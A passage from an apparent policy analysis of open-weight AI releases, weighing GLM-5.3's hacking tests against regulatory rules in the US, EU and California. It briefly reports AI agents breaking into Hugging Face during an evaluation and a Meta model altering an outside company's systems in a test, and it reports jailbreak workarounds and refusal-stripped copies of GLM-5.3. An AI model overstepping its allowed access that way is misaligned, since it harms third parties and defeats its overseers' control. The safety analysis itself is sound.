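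If taken literally, this standard would amount to a ban, as would any demand for complete proof of safety. OpenAI used a less demanding standard for gpt-oss. It concluded that the model had not reached High capability under the attacks it tried, and it published the weights while acknowledging that stronger attacks might achieve more. A workable rule would have to specify the attacker's resources, the level of help that counts as dangerous and the acceptable probability of error. Otherwise, one developer could release a model because its tests found no danger, while another with the same results withheld its model because the tests could not rule danger out.

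### The choice that nobody observed

These accounts come largely from the companies that made the decisions. A company chooses which tests to describe and how to explain its decision, and it may have unpublished reasons. The cases are also a biased sample, because a developer that evaluates carefully leaves more evidence to study. DeepSeek and Alibaba, for example, presented no comparable evaluations for their models that compete with gpt-oss, so outsiders can't tell whether those companies had good private evidence or had hardly considered the question.

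No one can observe what would have happened if a developer had made the opposite choice. If OpenAI had published the largest GPT-2 in February 2019, people might have flooded the internet with fake news, or they might have done no more harm than they did after its release that November. The lack of strong evidence of misuse could mean that the delay worked or that it was unnecessary. If OpenAI had withheld gpt-oss, some users would have chosen another open model, so even a full record of how people used gpt-oss would not be enough to measure how much the release added.

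Needlessly withholding a model is an especially hard mistake to detect because no one sees what would have happened if the weights had been released. A hosted version can show what customers try to do, but the people who most need their own copy of the weights may never use it. A company can therefore look prudent even if it has withheld many harmless models, though one that has published a dangerous model can look just as prudent for a time.

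Developers could make their decisions more informative by stating, before they test a model, which results would stop its release. OpenAI took a step in that direction in August 2019 when it said that malicious use might change its plan, but it did not say how much misuse would make it stop. Outsiders could at least check whether a developer had followed its own rule if it set that level in advance and let them inspect all the results.

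## Evidence from models already released

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can test the model and look for evidence of how people use it. The most useful recent case is GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) released in August 2026. Several groups have since measured its hacking ability, and supporters of open models have pointed to the lack of reported attacks.

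### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and offered it through its own service. It held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the delay as a temporary guardrail and contrasts it with the practice of OpenAI and Anthropic, which make organisations register before using the models most capable of hacking.

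Z.ai reports in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that cyber capability developed faster than it expected. The model has the same base as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had published in June. All the gains came from post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on benchmarks for building exploits, or working methods of attacking a flaw. A well-funded group with similar methods could perhaps have got much of that improvement from the June weights. Tests of GLM-5.2 as published would not have revealed this potential.

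Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals came with the downloaded weights, and several developers released versions with weakened refusals within days of the launch, according to Kumari (2026) in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. The two weeks gave Z.ai time to test and its partners a short head start, but did not provide lasting protection.

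### What the tests found

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published on September 29, reports Anthropic's tests comparing GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April and offered it only to trusted defenders because it could build sophisticated exploits by itself.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
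|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits for flaws in Google Chrome | 50 of 410 attempts (12%) | 56 of 410 attempts (14%) |
| Full control of a program's execution, on Anthropic's own benchmark | 4% | 6% |

The first result does not show that either model is better. If the attempts were independent, the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from GLM-5.3 doing 6 percentage points worse to doing 3 points better. The second benchmark is less informative because it used only 100 tasks. Two other open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored zero on it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. But if two equally capable models each tried 100 tasks and solved four in total, one model would have solved all four about one time in eight. So that benchmark alone is weak evidence that GLM-5.3 added much to what people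 could already download.

Better evidence comes from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that doesn't sell models. On September 17 it described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released, and estimated that the model was about four months behind the US frontier on a combination of cyber benchmarks. Anyone can download and modify GLM-5.3, whereas Kumari notes that some of the US models in the comparison were available only to vetted users.

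Fasano and colleagues also measured how often the model would engage with harmful cyber requests in simulated tests. It refused a direct request, but two simple workarounds succeeded 64 and 92 percent of the time, and a copy altered to remove its refusals complied in every case. None of these methods worked on safeguarded Claude models. Part of that difference is weak evidence about the quality of Claude's training, because nobody outside Anthropic can alter Claude's weights. But an attacker choosing between the two models cares how much help he can get, whatever the reason for the difference.

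Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it benefits if customers see open weights as dangerous. The blogger jyn mentions this motive in *A year to fix security* but agrees with the warning anyway. Anthropic's capability results also broadly match CAISI's. Anthropic's safeguard results depend more on its choice of tests, but outsiders can check them because the weights are public.

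The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on longer attacks that required several dependent steps. The model completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, and GLM-5.3 refused none of the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, though the tests were not identical. The gap between open and closed models therefore looks wider on these longer attacks than on single exploits.

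Irregular also found a reason to distrust the model's scores on finding flaws in public code. Code that the model remembered from training contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs the firm examined, Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports. A model that recalls a known flaw is less useful to an attacker than one that finds a new flaw. But memory cannot explain every result, since Anthropic's researchers used GLM-5.3 to find previously unknown flaws in a browser and combine them into a working exploit, with less than an hour of human attention and about a day of work by the model.

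Fasano and colleagues conclude from these results that the model's lax safeguards significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors. The tests support this if "available" means that attackers could use them. Whether attackers do use them depends on three things that nobody measured: whether they already have tools that work as well, whether they can afford to run the model, and whether their targets are as exposed as the software in the tests.

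### The argument from silence

Nathan Lambert had criticised such warnings since April in his AI newsletter and podcast, *Interconnects*. When Anthropic announced Mythos, many people feared that an open model of the same ability would arrive before the world's software was ready. Lambert thought they were combining too many unknowns. His more specific objections, as summarised in 4o4-ai's *Claude Mythos and misguided open weight fearmongering*, were that critics treated the gap between open and closed models as fixed and assumed that anyone who downloaded the weights could match the model's real-world effectiveness without the necessary computing power and tools.

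The first objection has weakened. By the end of August, less than five months after the Mythos announcement, people could download a model that built Chrome exploits about as often as Mythos did. The second is stronger. Tom's Hardware points out that running an altered copy of GLM-5.3 at a workable level takes enormous computing power. Attackers can rent servers, but that costs money and leaves records with the provider. But a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, combined two publicly known flaws into an exploit in eight hours, which would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

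On October 6, Lambert added in *The cyber risk discourse is broken* that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its release.

This is a fair reply to anyone who predicted a wave of attacks within weeks. It doesn't contradict Anthropic's results, because a model can be capable of attacks that nobody has yet carried out. Those results also don't show that attacks are happening. How far a month without a known attack should lower estimates of the danger depends mainly on whether the public would have heard about one.

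The best-documented large attack using AI suggests that withholding a model's weights might not have prevented its misuse. In mid-September 2025, hackers began using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic said that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that only a few of the intrusions succeeded. It blamed a group backed by the Chinese government, an accusation the Chinese embassy denied. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* reports that the company made the campaign public in November, about two months after it began.

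Anthropic ran the service that these hackers used, but Z.ai cannot see what someone does with GLM-5.3 on private servers. The victim may find the intruder's programs and traces of the break-in, but these may not show which model was used, if any. Often only a closed model's developer can link an attack to that model, so counts of publicly attributed attacks will tend to make closed models look more dangerous than open ones.

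Even with Anthropic's advantages, an equally large campaign that began the day the GLM-5.3 weights came out would have become public only around the end of October, three weeks after Lambert was writing.

Attackers may also need time to adopt a new tool. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that hackers were discussing GLM-5.2 on Russian-language forums. As with GPT-2, discussion shows interest but is far from an attack. Criminals who want quick profits might adopt a model within days if it were clearly better than what they had. An intelligence agency might spend months training it further and would then try to keep the result secret. Joshua Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects that attackers will be able to find unknown flaws "in the shadows", in which case outsiders could conclude very little from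 an absence of reports.

Lambert's side can answer that forecasts of disaster have a poor record. Saxe, who founded the team that tested cyber capabilities at Meta, takes the risks of open weights seriously. But his interview with ChinaTalk, *Cyber apocalypse now*, covers why AI has so far favoured defenders and why the "cyber Pearl Harbor" predicted since the early 2000s never happened. That record is a good reason to start by assigning a low probability to any particular forecast of disaster. It is a less reliable guide to models that can build exploits without expert help, because none existed until this year.

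### How long silence has to last

A short calculation shows when silence becomes informative. Suppose that attackers carry out a certain number of serious attacks with the model each month, that investigators publicly trace some share of them to the model, and that each disclosure takes two months. The expected number of disclosures is then

attacks per month × share traced × (months since release − 2)

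If attacks occur independently, the chance of hearing about none of them is *e*⁻ⁿ, where *n* is the expected number of attacks heard about. This chance falls to 5 percent when *n* reaches about 3. The table shows how many months after release this happens.

| Serious attacks per month | 5% traced | 20% traced | 50% traced |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every four months | 242 | 62 | 26 |
| One | 62 | 17 | 8 |
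| Four | 17 | 5.7 | 3.5 |

After five or six weeks, every entry in the table is still far in the future. With a two-month delay, there would be no reports by then however many attacks had occurred, so the lack of reports can't count as evidence. Even with no delay, one attack a month and a 20 percent chance of tracing each would leave a 77 percent chance of hearing nothing. Lambert's observation would be stronger evidence against very frequent attacks that investigators could trace quickly, which are the kind the most alarming warnings bring to mind.

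These figures are for ruling out a given rate of attacks with the usual confidence. A decision about the next release may need less evidence. In the decision model, publication breaks even when the probability of danger is 3.2 percent. Suppose a regulator is considering a new model much like GLM-5.3 and gives both a 5 percent probability of being dangerous, where "dangerous" means one serious attack a month. To get below 3.2 percent, the regulator needs GLM-5.3 to go without a reported attack for long enough that a dangerous model would have had at most a 63 percent chance of doing the same. That would take a little over four months if investigators trace 20 percent of attacks, and about eleven months if they trace only 5 percent.

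The share of misuse that is traced therefore matters as much as the time, and nobody has a good estimate of it. A regulator could try to raise it. Companies that rent out servers or host open models could report malicious use, and firms that investigate break-ins could record any model files they find on attackers' machines. Researchers could estimate the share by running authorised mock attacks with an open model and asking investigators who don't know how the attacks were done to identify the tools.

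Researchers could also look for GLM-5.3's effect on attacks without tracing individual attacks to it. If the model gives attackers a lot of help, they should start exploiting newly announced flaws sooner than they did before late August. Other models came out over the same summer, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mislead. A more convincing test would compare software that GLM-5.3 attacks well in tests with software it attacks badly, to see whether real attacks on the first kind rose faster.

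Observing one model for a long time is difficult because attackers change models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June. CAISI then found that Kimi K3 outperformed it on cyber tasks, and in August GLM-5.3 took the lead. If investigators watched for attacks with one model for seventeen months, attackers would mostly be using newer models by then. Investigators would do better to watch open-weight models as a group, though they would then learn less about which release caused the damage.

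Even a long silence would be poor evidence about the rare catastrophes that may dominate the expected loss.

### Benefits that people have observed

The clearest case of defenders needing open weights is also from the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, as METR later reported. Closed models refused to help Hugging Face investigate, so the company used open-weight models instead. *When guardrails go wrong*, a commentary published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, presents this as a clear example of open models making cyber defence easier.

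The July industry letter asserted that some defenders get help from open weights when they can't get it elsewhere, and this case confirms it. Vetting Hugging Face in advance could have prevented the refusals, but vetting a company during an attack may take too long.

But the case supports a narrower conclusion than the one in the commentary. Hugging Face did this work before GLM-5.3 existed, so the models already public were good enough for it. Someone who wanted to withhold GLM-5.3 could accept the facts of the case and point out that defenders would still have the tools Hugging Face used. An advocate of publishing the newest weights has to show that defenders can use them to do something they couldn't do with the previous ones.

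Z.ai argued that developers of open-source software and smaller security teams should also have advanced defensive tools, and it keeps a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). These figures are self-reported, and their value as evidence of a security benefit depends on how many of the flaws were new, how many were serious, and how many the projects have fixed.

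Anthropic's rival programme, Project Glasswing, gave Mythos to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This total isn't comparable with Z.ai's, because the companies may count differently and had different partners. Both also have a reason to report large numbers, Z.ai to justify publishing its weights and Anthropic to justify keeping its own private. Glasswing does show that defenders can gain a great deal from a model whose weights stay private, but not what defenders Anthropic didn't select would have found.

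Any count of good and bad uses will be skewed toward the good ones, because defenders usually report the flaws they find and their tools' developers advertise the results, while attackers keep their findings quiet. If the public record contains thousands of repaired flaws and no attacks, this difference in reporting is part of the reason. The record is still better evidence of benefits than advocates had in 2024, when Kapoor and colleagues called the economic benefits of openness largely undocumented.

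### How long withholding one model matters

If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3 private, the benefit would have lasted until somebody else published an equally capable model. The size of the benefit therefore depends on how quickly open models catch up.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities, based on two kinds of test. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On longer simulated attacks, it was closer to Opus 4.5, released the previous November. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

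Other estimates are similar. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in cyber capabilities, and a study summarised in 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452* estimated that the earlier GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind the closed frontier on offensive tasks. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* gives an estimate of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but for general rather than cyber capability.

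For a frontier company such as Anthropic, the gap roughly shows how long keeping its weights private denies attackers a model they can download and alter. For Mythos, that was about the time until GLM-5.3. For a company whose model leads only the open ones, the relevant figure is how long the next open developer takes to catch up. If Z.ai had withheld GLM-5.2 in June, Kimi K3 would have made that decision largely irrelevant the same summer. Withholding GLM-5.3 might have mattered for longer if Anthropic's zero scores for GLM-5.3's open rivals reflect a real difference.

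The gap is four to seven months partly because Z.ai, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek choose to publish their best models soon after training them, and it would widen if they all waited. One developer can reasonably cite the gap as evidence that its own restraint would achieve little, but a government negotiating with all the developers could not use it to show the same about a common rule.

Tom Uren (2026) is more pessimistic in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making cyber threats faster and more sophisticated. Uren takes the warning to mean that governments no longer believe they can confine powerful hacking tools to well-meaning users. He is probably right over a few years, but how long the tools stay confined still matters if defenders are repairing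 software in the meantime.

How much a delay helps depends on how fast defenders fix flaws. Suppose they fix 10 percent of the remaining exploitable flaws each month. About 95 percent of the original flaws would be left after two weeks, which is how long Z.ai waited, 66 percent after four months, and 48 percent after seven. If defenders fixed only 2 percent a month, 87 percent would be left even after seven months, and the delay would achieve little. As jyn observes, AI can now find and repair flaws quickly, and the hard part is getting the repairs installed.

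## Expert surveys and government rules

Since 2023, experts and governments have chosen several different rules for who should lose when the evidence about a model is inconclusive. Tests of the model and records of its use can't settle that choice. The choices show what informed people preferred and what officials were willing or legally able to do, but they are much weaker evidence of how dangerous any model is.

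### What experts agreed to in 2023

For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked experts how much they agreed with 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do. They used the term for companies that aim to build AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and also applied it to Microsoft and Meta. They invited 92 people and received 51 responses between April 26 and May 8, 2023.

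One of the statements describes a precautionary default, under which the labs "should not open-source powerful models" unless they "can demonstrate that it is sufficiently ...". Of the 51 respondents, 43 (84.3 percent) agreed, 29 of them strongly and 14 somewhat. Seven disagreed and one was neutral.

Respondents agreed with almost every statement in the survey, and support for this one was slightly below the average of 85.2 percent. It ranked 37th out of 50 by average strength of agreement, and only two statements had a larger share of respondents against them. By contrast, 98 percent thought that labs should assess a model's risks and commission outside audits before deploying it. The experts therefore agreed more on requiring developers to produce evidence than on keeping weights private when the evidence falls short.

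The researchers chose people for their knowledge of AGI safety and governance rather than at random. They acknowledge that they were probably biased towards experts they already knew, and that those who answered may differ from those who did not. Of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, 11 worked at Google DeepMind and one at Hugging Face. Dreksler also co-wrote the 2023 paper by Seger and colleagues that argued for withholding some weights. A survey of people who build and maintain open-source software could have produced quite different results.

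Commercial interest does not obviously explain the result. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents from AGI labs rated the statement 1.24 on average, compared with 1.36 for academics and 1.27 for people from civil society. But these groups were too small for the survey to detect a modest difference between them.

Of the 92 invited experts, 41 did not reply. If all of them had disagreed with the statement, agreement among those invited would have been 47 percent, and if all had agreed, it would have been 91 percent. Neither extreme is likely, and a response rate of 55 percent is high for surveys of AI researchers, but the 84.3 percent agreement among respondents is still an uncertain estimate of the whole invited group's views.

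The wording leaves more room for doubt, because the survey did not define "powerful" or "sufficiently safe", or specify when the labs should start following the rule. People could agree with it whether they thought a few reassuring tests were enough or wanted proof that almost ruled out a catastrophe. Schuett and colleagues suspect that abstract wording raised agreement throughout the survey. They did not ask respondents for their reasons or how dangerous they thought the models of 2023 were, so a respondent could support the rule while thinking that every existing model would pass.

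A survey about the default itself would have to describe an undecided case. Researchers could tell respondents that a model's tests neither established nor ruled out a serious danger, then ask whether the developer should publish the weights. They could also show a random half of respondents the precautionary statement and the other half the opposite one, that labs should publish unless someone demonstrates an unacceptable risk. If 84 percent agreed with the first statement and 60 percent with the second, roughly 44 percent or more of such people would agree with whichever one they were shown, and the 84 percent figure would be weak evidence of which default they preferred.

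### NTIA's decision to wait

The US government then consulted more widely. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to seek views on the risks and benefits of powerful models with public weights and to recommend a policy. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for comments in February 2024, received 332, and held two public events. It published its conclusions that July in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

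The comments gave NTIA arguments and information, but they were not a poll, and NTIA did not decide the matter by counting them. Anyone with a strong interest could submit one, and a company's submission and a student's each counted as one comment.

NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* sets out three options. The government could restrict the publication of weights, accept or promote openness, or keep evaluating models while building its ability to respond. NTIA chose the third, recommending that the government not restrict public weights "at this time" but preserve the option of restricting certain classes of model later.

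NTIA's reason was that the evidence did not definitively show either that restrictions were warranted or that they would *never* be appropriate. The second claim is much harder to prove than the first, because hardly any evidence could show that no future model will ever need a restriction. To treat the two sides equally, NTIA would have had to compare "restrictions are warranted now" with "restrictions are not warranted now". If neither of those is proved, a default has to decide, and NTIA let developers go on publishing. In effect, it adopted a presumption of openness and put the burden of proof on the government.

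The plan for doing so had three steps:

1. **Collect evidence.** The government would encourage standards for audits and disclosure, and compel audits and disclosure where appropriate. It would also pay for research, and keep a list of risks with indicators and thresholds for each.
2. **Evaluate it.** Officials would measure how long open models take to match the abilities of the leading closed ones, develop benchmarks for taking action, and keep enough experts on the staff to interpret the results.
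3. **Act on it.** If the risks rose, the government could restrict access to some models or take other measures.

NTIA did not set the thresholds, so nobody could tell in advance which findings would lead to a restriction. It also admitted that unless research and monitoring improved, the evidence to justify a restriction might appear only after somebody had developed or released a model with a dangerous ability. This is half of the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe.

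NTIA's wording covers closed models as well as open ones. If a closed model shows a dangerous ability first, the government has until an open model catches up to decide what to do, which is why the plan's second step measures the gap. The hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview gave this kind of warning in April 2026, and the weights of GLM-5.3 came out less than five months later. A government that had already agreed on a threshold could have acted in that time, at least towards developers within its reach, but one still deciding what counted as too dangerous would probably have run out of time.

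The warning also depends on closed models showing an ability before open ones do. There would be no gap to use if an open model showed the ability first, or if people restored or strengthened it by fine-tuning weights already published.

The plan needed an office that kept collecting evidence and let others see it. CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, was best placed to do this. By November 2026 it had a new name, no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, and it had stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Two former officials told the AP that the government had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. If the test results aren't public, outsiders can't tell whether officials are not restricting open weights because the evidence is reassuring or because nobody is looking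 at it.

### The European Union's rebuttable presumption

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold or of learning that it will. With the notification, the developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds that the arguments are not supported well enough, the model remains classified as posing a systemic risk.

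This is a rebuttable presumption. The developer of a model above the threshold has to produce evidence that persuades the Commission the model is not a systemic risk, and if the evidence is inconclusive, the model stays classified as one. The Commission may also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but then it has to justify the decision using criteria such as the model's abilities and number of users.

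A common estimate of the number of training operations multiplies six by the number of weights used for each token and the number of tokens in the training text. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights and about 15.6 trillion tokens, comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the limit. DeepSeek's V3, the basis for R1, uses only 37 billion of its weights for each token, so with 14.8 trillion tokens it comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the limit. Yet an updated R1 scored higher on general benchmarks than Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had treated as potentially dangerous.

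The number is useful because a developer can calculate it before training begins. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* treats such a measure as a screen, not a definition of risk, because further training that takes little computing power can change what a model can do without pushing it over the line. GLM-5.3, for example, gained all its new hacking ability in post-training. The article recommends combining the screen with tests for dangerous abilities, checks for important changes after training, and an analysis of how the developer will release the model, including whether it will publish the weights.

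Open models get lighter treatment in Europe only below the line. A developer that publishes a model's weights, architecture and information about its use under a free and open licence does not have to prepare the technical documentation that the Act requires of others, though it still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. If the model poses a systemic risk, the developer loses this exemption and takes on four further duties:

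- It must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including attempts to make it misbehave.
- It must assess and reduce systemic risks.
- It must track serious incidents and report them.
- It must protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack.

None of these duties automatically bans publishing weights, so a developer can classify its model as a systemic risk, carry out the duties and publish. But the duties to protect the model and to report incidents are hard to apply to open weights, because the developer no longer controls the copies or sees how people use them. The duty to reduce risks is the one that could keep weights private. If hostile fine-tuning would restore a dangerous ability and the developer cannot reduce the risk another way, it may have to withhold the weights to comply.

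The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is necessary and appropriate. The burden of proof therefore shifts from the developer, when a model is classified, to the Commission, when it seeks a restriction. According to the Act's preamble, early notification is especially important when a developer plans an open release, because ensuring compliance may be harder afterwards.

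A voluntary code that accompanies the Act goes further. Developers who signed its safety chapter promised to put a model on the market only if they had found its systemic risks acceptable, with a margin for uncertainty. That is a precautionary default, although each company is the first to judge its own model. Meta, then the best-known American publisher of open weights, refused to sign the code in 2025. Developers in Europe therefore bear the burden of proof for a model's classification under a binding rule, but for its release under a voluntary one.

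### California's condition on release

California's legislature came closer to a binding condition on release. In 2024 it passed SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and at a cost of over $100 million. Llama 3.1 was well below this compute threshold but above the European one.

The bill prohibited a developer from making such a model publicly available if there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or a version derived from it, would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, which was a limited test of marginal risk.

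An early version had required much stronger proof. It exempted developers from most of its duties if they could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that a model had a hazardous capability, or came close to having one, after allowing for a safety margin and for later modification. This would probably have been hard to do, since the trial by Hong and colleagues could not rule out a doubling of novices' success. The final version dropped this test and required reasonable care.

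Before release, the bill would have required the developer to write a safety plan, test the model and decide whether the risk was unreasonable. The developer would have had to produce evidence but would not have needed the state's approval. If California's attorney general later sued, the state would have had to persuade the court. A developer with inconclusive tests could have published the weights despite the bill's precautionary tone, and would probably have won the case unless the court thought it careless to publish on such evidence.

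That last possibility was important because a risk can be unreasonable without being likely. In the decision model's main example, publication is a mistake whenever the probability of danger is above 3.2 percent. If a court used that figure, the attorney general would have had to show that the probability was more likely than not above 3.2 percent, which is far easier than showing that the model was more likely than not to be dangerous. Developers who published weights would also have had more to worry about than others, because the condition covered many versions modified by strangers. The bill required developers to be able to shut down a model, but only the copies they controlled.

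Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model, without considering whether the system would operate in a high-risk setting. He argued that any solution should be based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

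Newsom rejected this rule without finding that open weights are safe or choosing a general default. His objection about size concerns what triggers the duties, and it applies to the European threshold too. His demand for empirical analysis comes closer to a presumption of openness, because a regulator without enough evidence would have to wait. But he also wrote that California must not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

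In 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a different law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report on new models and notify the state of serious safety incidents. It keeps much of the burden of production from SB 1047 but drops that bill's condition on release, which could have made publishing a model's weights unlawful.

### The American framework of 2026

Federal policy changed after Anthropic announced Mythos's capabilities in April 2026. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

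Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they released it to other trusted partners. They could also work with officials to choose those partners, who would use the model to strengthen critical infrastructure. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or any requirement for permission to publish a model. It does not mention open weights.

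On paper, then, nobody had to prove anything before publishing, but practice was different for at least some closed models. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The think tank, which opposes the administration on many issues, concludes that the programme is voluntary in name only.

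The sequence supports this conclusion, although OpenAI may have had other reasons to cooperate. A developer that has seen a competitor's models taken off the market will want to satisfy officials even if no law requires it to. If officials remain unsure about a model, the developer may have to wait, so in practice the burden of persuasion has moved to the developer, even though the law has not put it there.

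The government probably could not make this arrangement binding. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block any permit requirement that lacked plausible support in a statute. An essay for the Harvard Law Review calls the export rules a strained fit for the action against Anthropic. A Biden administration rule would have created an export category for model weights, but it would not have covered published weights, and the Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025.

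### The exemption for open weights

On August 4 the administration described the finished framework to AI companies at a closed White House meeting. Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026) cites two people familiar with the discussions as saying that the administration would not safety-test open-weight models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported the exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*.

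Accounts of the exemption's scope differ. Hess says it covers American companies' open models, while The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that Chinese ones were exempt too. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that the framework applies only to closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, but that open models might face review later if their capabilities advanced sharply. These reports rely on unnamed sources and largely on the same meeting, so their agreement on the main point is weaker confirmation than the number of outlets suggests.

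The administration's public explanation was about regulation in general. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told reporters that American open-source AI had a "tremendous role" and that any regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours, according to The Straits Times. This is a reason to avoid fixed legal requirements, but it does not explain why a flexible, voluntary test should include closed models and leave out open ones.

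A better argument for the exemption is that open models usually trail closed ones, so officials can test the most capable closed models to learn what open models will soon be able to do. A small testing office may also do best to concentrate on the most capable systems. But the early warning from testing closed models helps only if officials use it to make decisions about the open models that follow, and under the exemption they have no occasion to do so.

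MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, agrees with the industry campaign that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but argues that they should still face review. His example is Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which altered an outside company's systems during a test after a contractor failed to isolate it properly. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version. MacCarthy sees no reason why deciding to publish weights should excuse a company from tests it would otherwise face.

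The government could test an open model after removing its refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, to measure what the weights make possible. A common objection is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them, but that is a reason to run this kind of test. MacCarthy answers the objection by noting that people can also get round the safeguards of closed models. This is true, but it is a weaker answer because only the developer of a closed model can respond when this happens.

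In the decision model, at a 5 percent probability of danger, a test with an 80 percent detection rate raises the value of the decision about open weights from zero to about 0.56. For a closed model whose safeguards cut the gain to 0.9 and the loss to 3, the same test raises the value of release only from 0.71 to 0.74. On these assumptions, the test adds about sixteen times as much value for the open model, the kind the framework leaves out.

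MacCarthy also wants the government to be able to ban open models that fail. He accepts that the weights would still be available abroad, but points out that most people download them from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and many of the companies providing these services are subject to American law. A ban would work best against models too large to run without rented servers.

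For developers outside American jurisdiction, he proposes cooperation with China and suggests making safety tests a condition of access to the US market. The testing requirement would give foreign companies a reason to submit their models only if they hoped to earn money from American customers, and it would not by itself stop a developer from putting the weights online.

The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on October 13, when Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, listed the range of models it covers among the matters still unclear in *The Many Open Questions*. A secret threshold may keep attackers from learning what the government can detect, but developers can't prepare evidence for a standard they haven't seen, and critics can't check whether officials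 apply it consistently.

Later measures have not supplied a rule for deciding whether to publish weights. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. Its promises include internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on December 3 the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. Both deadlines concern how companies supervise their models.

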